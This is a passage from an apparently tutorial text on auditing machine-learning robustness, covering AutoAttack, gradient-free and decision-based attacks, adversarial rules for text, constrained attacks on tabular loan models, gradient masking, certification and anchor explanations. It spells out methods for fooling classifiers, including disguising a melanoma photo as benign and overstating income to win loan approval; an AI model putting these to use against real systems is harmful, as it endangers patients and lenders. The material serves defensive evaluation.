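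The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. At each iteration it approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface while keeping it close to the original. For each photograph, it reports the distance to the closest adversarial example it found. If that distance is 5/255, the photograph fails under a budget of 8/255 but survives this attack under 4/255, though FAB may have missed a closer example.

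Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can still fool a model that masks them. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, sends the result to the model, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack runs it with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. The first attack finds adversarial examples for 200 of them, leaving 700. The auditor runs the second attack only on those 700, since one adversarial example is enough to show that the model is not robust on a photograph. The second attack leaves 640, FAB leaves 635 and Square Attack leaves 620, so the robust accuracy is at most 62 per cent. Square Attack, which needs the most queries, had to run on only 635 photographs instead of 900.

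Different attacks break different images, and some fail completely on a particular model. A model by Xiao and colleagues classified 79.28 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while the two versions of Auto-PGD left 39.99 and 32.34 per cent of images correctly classified, Square Attack left 20.44 per cent, and the four attacks together left 18.50 per cent. These results would not have shown which attack to use on the Atzmon model, where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67 per cent, almost the full accuracy on unaltered images, and FAB left 40.73 per cent.

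The standard settings don't suit every classifier. A model with seven lesion types has only six wrong classes to target, so the auditor has to reduce the number of targets from nine to at most six. With two classes, the DLR loss can't be computed because there is no third logit, but the auditor can use the difference between the two logits instead.

### AutoAttack from 2020 to 2026

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these models, 49 always gave the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original one came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein used the same settings throughout, so the improvement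 did not depend on an expert's knowledge of each defence. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still the standard test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls it the de facto gold standard. However, stronger attacks have existed for years. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) let a program choose which attacks to combine. Its combinations did at least as well as existing ones on all but one of 45 leading defences. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report lower robust accuracy than earlier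 methods on nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations. Their program learns which starting points work against a model and stops attacking the images that are hardest to break.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and that an auditor cannot use extra computing time to tighten its estimate. They built combinations of minimum-change attacks that an auditor can run at three levels of compute. Across 13 defences, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the L2 norm and 10 under L-infinity.

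All three comparisons come from people promoting a rival method, but this matters less than usual because anyone with the model can check an adversarial example with a single query. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum for an audit. A developer who offers only FGSM or a short PGD run has not met that minimum. An auditor with time left should add a newer combination of attacks and an attack designed for the particular model.

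### Searching through queries

An auditor without access to the weights can still search in several ways. If the model returns a score for each class, the auditor can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and comparing the scores. For a photograph with 433,200 pixel values, this takes 866,400 queries per gradient, so practical attacks change many pixels at once. Some estimate the slope along random directions. Others, like Square Attack, try changes without estimating the gradient and keep those that help. These searches all depend on small differences in the scores. If the service rounds its scores to whole percentages, a change that lowers the correct class from 82.3 to 81.8 per cent appears to have no effect, and the search has to take larger steps.

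When the model returns only the predicted class, almost every query gives the same answer, so the auditor can't tell whether the search is getting closer. A decision-based attack therefore starts from an image that already gets the desired answer. To disguise a melanoma, the auditor might take a photograph that the model calls "benign" and blend it with the melanoma photograph. Halving the interval between the two images ten times locates the point where the answer changes, with an error of about a thousandth of the distance between them. The search then moves along the boundary, looking for points that are still "benign" but closer to the melanoma photograph, and succeeds if the distance drops below the budget. RayS, the attack that gave flattering results in another ranking, is a variant that moves every pixel by the same amount, flips the direction for whole blocks of pixels, and keeps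 a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary.

The remaining method is to attack a substitute model and try the resulting examples on the real one. Szegedy and colleagues found that altered digits made for one small network caused errors on another 20.3 per cent of the time, while larger random noise caused none. This method needs only one query to the real model per image, but its success rate depends on how alike the two models are, so a low rate is weak evidence of the real model's robustness.

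### Rules and test suites for text

A word can't move by a small fraction of its value, so a search in text tries replacements. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro (2018) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It generates paraphrases of a sentence by translating it into Portuguese and French and back, and sends each paraphrase to the model until the answer changes. To reject paraphrases that alter the meaning, it computes

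S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

where P(x′|x) is the probability of getting x′ when x goes through the translation and back. Dividing by P(x|x), the probability of getting the original sentence back, makes scores comparable between sentences. Ribeiro set the threshold at 0.0008, the value that best matched crowdworkers' judgements about which pairs meant the same.

The next step turns single failures into general rules. If rewording "What color is it?" as "Which color is it?" changes the model's answer, the program proposes several replacement rules, from "What" → "Which" to the narrower "What" + noun → "Which" + noun. It discards rules that preserve the meaning in less than 90 per cent of cases, such as "What" → "Which", which would produce "Which is he doing?" From the rest, it picks a short list that causes as many different errors as possible, and a person reviews the list. Ribeiro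 calls the results semantically equivalent adversarial rules.

On a model that answered questions about pictures, the "Which" + noun rule made 3.9 per cent of all correct answers wrong, and replacing "color" with "colour" did the same to 2.2 per cent. On a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, changing "is" to "was" reversed 4 per cent of correct answers. Ribeiro asked 26 people with training in machine learning to write such rules. On the picture questions, their rules made 3.0 per cent of correct answers wrong, against 14.2 per cent for the generated rules that the same people accepted. Their review was essential, because many of the generated rules changed the meaning, and on average they accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 for that task. The method works poorly on long texts. It also misses failures that appear only when someone rearranges a sentence, because translation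 tends to keep the sentence's structure.

An auditor can also start from what the model should do. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and three colleagues published in 2020, groups these expectations by language ability, such as handling negation or names, and uses three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food was not good." An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing the city name in a complaint. A directional test makes a change that should move the score one way. For example, adding "I will never come back" to a review should not make it more positive. The auditor uses templates to produce hundreds of sentences from each idea and reports a failure rate for each test. The tests are easy to rerun on the next version of the model, but they cover only failures that somebody thought of, whereas the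 search for rules can find unexpected ones like "colour".

### Constrained search in tables

In a table, the search has to keep every altered row possible. Take the loan applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 10,000 euros and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25, and suppose that the model computes

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 8 × ratio − 0.3

and approves loans with a score above zero. The applicant scores −0.3. An attack designed for images would lower only the ratio, to 0.20, and reach a score of 0.1 with an impossible application.

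A constrained search changes only the fields that the applicant controls and recalculates the rest. If the applicant overstates their income by 5 per cent, to 42,000 euros, the ratio falls to 0.238 and the score is still about −0.1. At 44,000 euros, the ratio is 0.227, the score is about 0.08, and the model approves the loan. The smallest overstatement that gets the loan approved is about 3,100 euros. The model's decision is therefore robust under a threat model that allows income to be overstated by up to 5 per cent, but not under one that allows 10 per cent. The gradient must also account for the change in the ratio. The income column alone gives an increase in the score of 0.05 per thousand euros, but a higher income also lowers the ratio, so the score initially rises by 0.10 per thousand euros.

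PGD can work under such constraints if the auditor adds a repair step after each move to round whole numbers, restore fixed fields and recalculate dependent ones. It does not work on models made of decision trees, which are common for tables, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. An evolutionary search works on both differentiable and tree-based models. It keeps a collection of altered rows, combines and varies them at random, and retains those that come closest to changing the model's answer while breaking the fewest constraints. TabularBench, a public benchmark that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced in 2024, tests models for finance, healthcare and security with a combination of a gradient attack and an evolutionary search.

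### What to record

Evaluations that use the same named attack can run it with different settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from AutoAttack, but leaves out FAB, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. The paper states and explains these changes, but a summary that said only "tested with AutoAttack" would omit them. Each change could raise the measured robust accuracy or make it less certain.

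Durgule's paper properly describes its attack in little space, giving the range of the pixel values, the norm and budget, the loss, the step size, the number of iterations and restarts, the random seeds, and the rule that the worst restart counts. An auditor should add the exact version of the model and of the attack software, the list of test inputs with their labels, any resizing before the model, the order of the attacks, and the number of queries used. For text, the record should also include the rules that reviewers rejected, and for tables, the constraints and the repair step.

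Some models' answers vary randomly, which makes a long series of attacks misleading. If a model classifies an unaltered photograph correctly 99 per cent of the time, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one error, even if no attempt changes a pixel. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns of this effect. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step and reported mean results over five runs. The auditor should record how many wrong answers the model had to give before an attack counted as a success.

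Recording the step at which each attack first succeeded also helps the auditor judge whether the search ran long enough. If some attacks first succeed at steps 18, 19 and 20 of a 20-step run, the auditor should repeat the search with more steps until the number of successful attacks stops rising.

The adversarial examples are the most useful part of the record. In the example of 1,000 photographs, the attacks succeeded on 280 that the model had first classified correctly. A second auditor can check those 280 files in minutes by confirming that each change is within the budget and running the model once on each file. The files should store the pixel values at full precision, or the first auditor should confirm that each attack still works after the values are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacks failed on the other 620 correctly classified photographs, and the second auditor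 can check that result only by running the search again.

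## Judging what a robustness result shows

In the example of 1,000 photographs, the attacks succeeded on 280 and failed on 620. Each success refutes the robustness claim for that photograph, but a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. In this literature, a defence is any change to a model or its training that is meant to make the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way around a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

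A successful attack counts against a robustness claim only if the change falls within the threat model that the developer claimed and the original label remains correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a developer who claims robustness to changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5. An attack that changes every pixel value by less than 0.1 can still exceed that limit, in which case it shows that the claim is narrow but not that it is false.

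For any set of test photographs, the true robust accuracy lies between two shares that an auditor can measure:

share with a certificate ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives every attack

To find the share of photographs that survive every attack, the auditor has to check the results photograph by photograph. Suppose a model classifies 900 photographs correctly and two attacks each make it misclassify 200 of them. A report that lists the attacks separately will show 700 survivors for each, but if the two sets of 200 don't overlap, only 500 photographs survive both.

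A failed search for adversarial examples is stronger evidence of robustness if the search was likely to find one had it existed. There is reason for caution, because researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

### Gradient masking and its signs

The most common reason for a misleading failure is gradient masking. The model whose logits were multiplied by 100, which left PGD without a direction to follow, is one case. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of a defence, and they found three causes:

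- Shattered gradients come from a step with no useful slope, such as rounding every pixel value to one of eight levels, or from unstable arithmetic.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. The direction that works for one random draw may not work for the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from a long loop of computation, which can make the slope enormous or reduce it to nothing.

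An attacker can still find adversarial examples when a model uses a rounding step, randomness or a long loop. For the rounding step, the attacker runs the model as it is but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples. For a random model, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For a long loop, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

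A common sign of gradient masking is that weak attacks outperform strong ones. The checks below come from Athalye and colleagues, except the last, which is from the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Result if the search works properly |
|---|---|
| Compare one-step and many-step attacks | Many steps find more adversarial examples |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | White-box attacks find more |
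| Try 100,000 or more random changes per image | They find nothing that the gradient attack missed |
| Raise the budget | The attack succeeds more often |
| Remove the limit on the budget | The attack succeeds on every image |
| Double the number of iterations | The success rate stays the same |

Checks on the budget can reveal a failed attack. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must then assign them all to the same class, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10 per cent. A measured robust accuracy of 40 per cent at that budget would prove that the attack had failed.

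A wrong result on one of these checks is good evidence that the search failed, but a search can also fail without producing one. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs aren't sufficient. Their argument concerns defences that inject random noise into the network.

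### What happened when outsiders tested published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and each was tested under the threat model set in its paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven, to 5 and 9 per cent for two more, and to 55 per cent for the seventh.

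The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to classify them correctly. The version by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 0.031, in line with its developers' claim.

Researchers responded by designing attacks tailored to their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defence papers with such adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome. They broke every one using only techniques that other researchers had already published. The developers of twelve defences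 accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

All thirteen defences failed, which shows that a developer can test a defence with an adaptive attack, get it through peer review and still be badly wrong about its robustness. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail.

One of the thirteen was a detector by Roth and colleagues. It rejects an image as adversarial if random noise changes the logits in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images about which the classifier is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images abnormally close to the boundary between classes. The detector can catch both kinds. Roth and colleagues claimed to detect 71.4 per cent of attacks at 8/255, and their results contained no clear warning sign that the detector was weak. Tramèr and colleagues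 used a different attack, altering the input until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17 per cent of the altered images, or 10 per cent in a version with more sources of noise. When the attack also allowed for the noise, the detector caught none.

Another of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Changing the image by less than 0.1 per cent can alter which activations remain, so the logits jump and the gradient at any one point is useless. Xiao and colleagues ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and claimed 50.0 per cent robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random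 points around the image at each step, and after 100 steps accuracy was 0.16 per cent.

*RobustBench* also includes a model with this defence. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50 per cent. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had lowered the figure by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished. They reran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the figure by more than 0.2 points. An auditor who stopped at 18.50 per cent would have rightly rejected the developers' claim, but would still have reported more than twice the robust accuracy measured with 30 restarts.

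The ranking excludes models that have zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation loop before answering, because no standard attack is reliable on them. An auditor given such a model should plan an adaptive attack from the start. The auditor should also ask for working code and the trained weights, because Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defences than attacking them.

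### The checklist, and the quality of the attack software

The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues contains a checklist of common mistakes. Among other things, it tells evaluators to:

- assume that the attacker knows how the defence works
- attack the whole system, including any step that cleans up the image first
- report ordinary accuracy next to robust accuracy
- include an attack without gradients and one that sees only the predicted class
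- run the same attack on a similar model without the defence, where it should succeed.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Useless defences may satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy them all. An audit contract that required a defence to satisfy every item in order to pass would misuse the checklist.

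The checklist also assumes that the attack software works. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AttackBench* with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image. They plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and measured the area above the curve, which is larger for a better attack. An attack's optimality is its area divided by the area for the best results of all the attacks combined. If the area is 60 per cent of the plot for the combination and 45 per cent for one attack, that attack's optimality is 75 per cent.

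The same attack could score very differently depending on who programmed it. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in its original version and 26 per cent in a public library. The library used five random starting points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. A higher limit on passes would probably shrink the gap. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97 and 39.1 per cent because they used different loss functions by default, a difference that more computing time would not remove. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. No attack reached 100 per cent, and even that score would only match the best known results, since nobody knows the true worst case.

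### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could write them. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its original level. The benchmark has 51 defences as researchers released them and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 11 of the 51 and 13 of the 24. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises (18) but fewer of the research defences.

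Many of the agents' failures to break a defence had little to do with its robustness. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the remedy.

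These figures date from March 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An auditor can safely use one because any adversarial example it finds is easy to confirm, but the auditor learns little about the classifier if the agent finds nothing.

### Certificates

A certificate proves that no allowed change alters the prediction on a given input, and there are three main ways to obtain one.

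Exact verification treats the network as a set of equations. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. For each combination of on and off units, the network is linear, and a solver can find the lowest possible margin exactly. The solver works through the combinations that can occur within the budget, discarding as many as it can, and ends with either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. However, 50 undecided units allow about 10^15 combinations. The problem is hard in theory even for networks with a single layer, and in practice exact verification is limited to small networks or very small budgets.

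Bound propagation is faster because it only computes a range for every activation. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so it can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two units, u and v, both copy the pixel, and the margin is u − v + 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, so the prediction can't change. The simplest form of bound propagation treats u and v as independent and computes a lowest margin of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it can't certify the prediction. With a budget of 0.04, the lowest margin is 0.46 − 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.02, and it can. More precise versions track how the units depend on the pixels, which takes more computation. A prediction without a certificate may still be robust, and Croce and colleagues say that certified figures are often far below the true ones, especially if the developer didn't train the model with certification in mind.

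Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a new one. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and answers with the class that the original model gives most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

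where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

The auditor has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the auditor can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of 0.95. Certifying one photograph this way takes 100,000 runs of the model. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover the faster original if the developer sells that instead.

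A certificate for one norm may guarantee little under another. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 1.74. For a photograph with 433,200 pixel values, it is 20.6. Both are larger than an R of 0.95, so a certificate with that radius covers neither change.

Certified accuracy is well below accuracy under attack. Using the smoothing guarantee they developed, described above, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images in 2019 at an L2 budget of 0.5. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certified about 40 per cent in 2022 with a specially designed network that classified only about 55 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The best accuracy under attack on the same dataset and budget is about 75 per cent. Much of this 35-point gap reflects the accuracy on unaltered images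 that developers give up to make a network certifiable. Because the two figures come from different networks, the gap doesn't measure how loose the certificates are.

Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that a certificate covers only the inputs someone has checked. If 400 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs have certificates, an auditor can estimate, within a margin of error, the share of similar photographs that would get one. The auditor still doesn't know whether the next patient's photograph would. The clinic can find out by running the certification on that photograph, if it has enough computing power.

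### The best results so far

Attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has improved slowly since 2018, when it was 47 per cent. The best model in the *RobustBench* ranking reached 66.56 per cent in 2021. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 74 per cent, and Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues reported 75.28 per cent. On ImageNet at 4/255, Amini's team reported 62.12 per cent, while Wang, Li and colleagues reached about 71 per cent with a very large network and far more training data. All of these models use adversarial training, which now requires an enormous amount of computation. The largest training run for CIFAR-10 used 300 million distinct images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

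That paper claims a higher 76.63 per cent on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Its network contains coupled oscillators that start in a random state, so its answers vary, and *RobustBench* would not admit it. Comparing it with other randomized defences is fairer, and the best earlier result the paper cites under the same protocol is 71.29 per cent. The paper also reports attacks without gradients and attacks transferred from another network, but both are weak tests of this model. Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks without gradients did poorly against randomized models, and Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

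In the paper, raising each oscillator's dimensions from two to four sharply reduced robust accuracy, although ordinary accuracy improved. The developers see this as a sign that robustness depends on particular dynamics, but it could also mean that the two-dimensional setting interferes with the attacks. An adaptive attack by an outside team would help decide between these explanations, and until one is done, the reported robust accuracy shouldn't count as a record.

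More computing power alone may not bring robust accuracy close to 100 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy grows with the size of the model and of the training set, and predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent. In a small study, they also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent too. In some images the attack had changed what the picture showed, so the original label was no longer correct. If an auditor counts such images as successful attacks, the share of images that survive the attack is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the model looks less robust than it is. In an audit of the skin-lesion classifier, a dermatologist should check whether the original labels are still correct in a sample of the successful attacks.

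### What an adversarial example says about the model's reasons

An adversarial example shows that the model's answer changed, but not what the model had relied on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that models rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

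In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. trained a network on images with apparently wrong labels. They slightly altered a picture of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, choosing the new classes at random, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing, so it must have learned something about real cats from altered pictures of other things.

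*Distill* published several replies in the same year. Goh found that some visible features could have leaked into the training set, because a change towards "cat" may also make an image look very slightly more like a cat. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that gave every class the label of the next one, so that relying on visible features would lead to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy, and Goh's objection has much less force there. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Such examples are simply errors of one model. The two positions are compatible, since non-robust features can explain many adversarial examples without explaining all of them.

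More recent work on privacy offers indirect support. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make a face-recognition network rely more on non-robust features. An attacker's success rate in reconstructing recognisable faces from the network fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent, while the network remained accurate. This would be expected if the network had switched to patterns that predict identity but mean nothing to a person, though the experiment measures those patterns only through their effects.

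For the skin-lesion classifier, an adversarial example could reflect an error peculiar to that network, a faint pattern that really is associated with melanoma, or a spurious correlation with a trace left by one clinic's camera. An auditor can rarely tell which from the altered pixels, but can try the same altered photographs on a second model trained elsewhere. If the second model also misclassifies them, an error peculiar to the first network becomes less likely, but both models could still rely on the same spurious correlation.

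### Whether small changes matter in use

Critics object that a buyer can learn little about deployment from attacks within a norm ball. Fraudsters use masks and cropped images, real photos may contain rulers or be poorly lit, and none of these changes stays within 8/255 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues accepted in 2019 that the threat model is highly limited. They even doubted the standard example of the altered road sign, because few people stand to gain money by confusing a self-driving car.

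Their defence was that a precise threat model produces claims others can refute, and that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. They acknowledged that passing the test doesn't imply robustness to larger changes. The test also won't help a hospital choose among five ordinary products, because networks without special training have close to zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so all five will fail.

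The test may also be worth running when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure, while a search can find one directly. This argument is convincing for changes that could occur by chance, such as an unlucky combination of angle and lighting, but weaker for optimised noise, which a camera will practically never produce.

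Croce and colleagues found that, among the models they collected, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on images from other sources. This is some evidence of a wider benefit, but models with higher robust accuracy often had higher ordinary accuracy too, which could account for part of the pattern. Croce and colleagues also warn that ranking well in their comparison doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in use.

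All the highly robust models in their collection were also less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 95 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly but none that attackers have altered, while a robust one classifies 92 per cent of unaltered photographs and 66 per cent of altered ones correctly. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 4.3 per cent of the photographs. An insurer that pays claims on uploaded pictures might face that many, but a clinic that takes its own photographs almost certainly doesn't.

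## Finding anchor rules for a prediction

A search for an anchor looks for the part of an input that keeps the prediction the same when everything else changes, whereas an adversarial search looks for a small change that alters the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018), partly to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier technique. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input, which gives every feature a positive or negative weight. In the film review "This movie is not bad", the word "not" gets a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would mispredict the classifier's output, because nothing in a list of weights shows which other inputs they apply to. An anchor is an if-then rule, so it applies exactly when its conditions hold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July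 2026, describes anchors as a widely used baseline for judging other explanation methods.

### Precision and coverage

For "This movie is not bad", Ribeiro and colleagues found the anchor {"not", "bad"}. If a sentence contains both words, their sentiment network almost always predicts "positive", whatever the other words are. If either word is missing, the anchor gives no information about the prediction.

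Write x for the input, f(x) for the predicted class and A for a rule, with A(x) = 1 if x meets all of the rule's conditions. The perturbation distribution, D, is the source of altered inputs z, and D(z|A) is the same source restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule. The two measures of a rule are

precision: prec(A) = E_{D(z|A)} [ 1[f(z) = f(x)] ]

coverage: cov(A) = E_{D(z)} [ A(z) ]

where E stands for the average over samples from the distribution in the subscript. Suppose a program generates 5,000 altered versions of the review, and 1,200 of them still contain both "not" and "bad". If the network calls 1,160 of those positive, the rule's estimated precision is 1,160/1,200, or 97 per cent, and its coverage is 1,200/5,000, or 24 per cent.

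An anchor's precision measures agreement with the model's prediction, not with the true label. If the model wrongly classifies a melanoma as benign, the anchor for that prediction can still have a precision of 99 per cent.

Nobody can compute the precision exactly, since that would take every possible altered input. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore accept a rule as an anchor if A(x) = 1 and

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

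With τ set to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, the procedure should wrongly accept a rule with a precision below 95 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability in this condition comes from the random sampling, since a rule's precision is a fixed number. A rule that lists every feature of the input always passes but describes only that input, so the search aims for the passing rule with the greatest coverage.

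### Building a rule one condition at a time

A sentence of 20 words has about a million possible rules, because each word can be in the rule or out of it. The search can't test them all, so it builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one more condition to each current rule.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision and keep the best B of them.
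4. Check which of these pass the threshold, and remember the passing rule with the most coverage.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, dropping any candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far, until no candidates are left.

The set of B rules is the beam, and Ribeiro and colleagues use B = 10. A made-up run on "This movie is not bad" shows why keeping more than one rule helps. Suppose keeping "movie" alone leaves the answer positive in 58 per cent of samples, "not" in 54 per cent, "bad" in 51 per cent, and the other two words in fewer. A search with a beam of one would choose "movie", then add "not", and reach 97 per cent only with {"movie", "not", "bad"}. A beam of ten keeps all five single words after the first round, so the second round includes {"not", "bad"}, which also reaches 97 per cent. If the program keeps each word of the original sentence half the time, the two-word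 rule applies to about a quarter of the samples and the three-word rule to about an eighth. The search stops after the second round because adding a word to any two-word rule would halve its coverage.

Step 3 uses most of the queries to the model. Giving every candidate rule the same number of samples would waste many samples on rules that are unlikely to be chosen, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is an arm, and pulling it means drawing an altered input that satisfies the rule and sending it to the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction is the same as for the original input and 0 otherwise.

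The program chooses which arm to pull with KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. When it needs a single winner, it repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest observed precision (the leader) and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε = 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. For example, if the leader's lower bound is 0.84 and the rival's upper bound is 0.93, the program picks the leader, even though the rival may be slightly better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. For a beam of ten, the program compares the weakest of the top ten with the strongest candidate outside them. This ε is a tolerance for comparing rules, not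 the perturbation budget of an adversarial test.

### How many samples a rule needs

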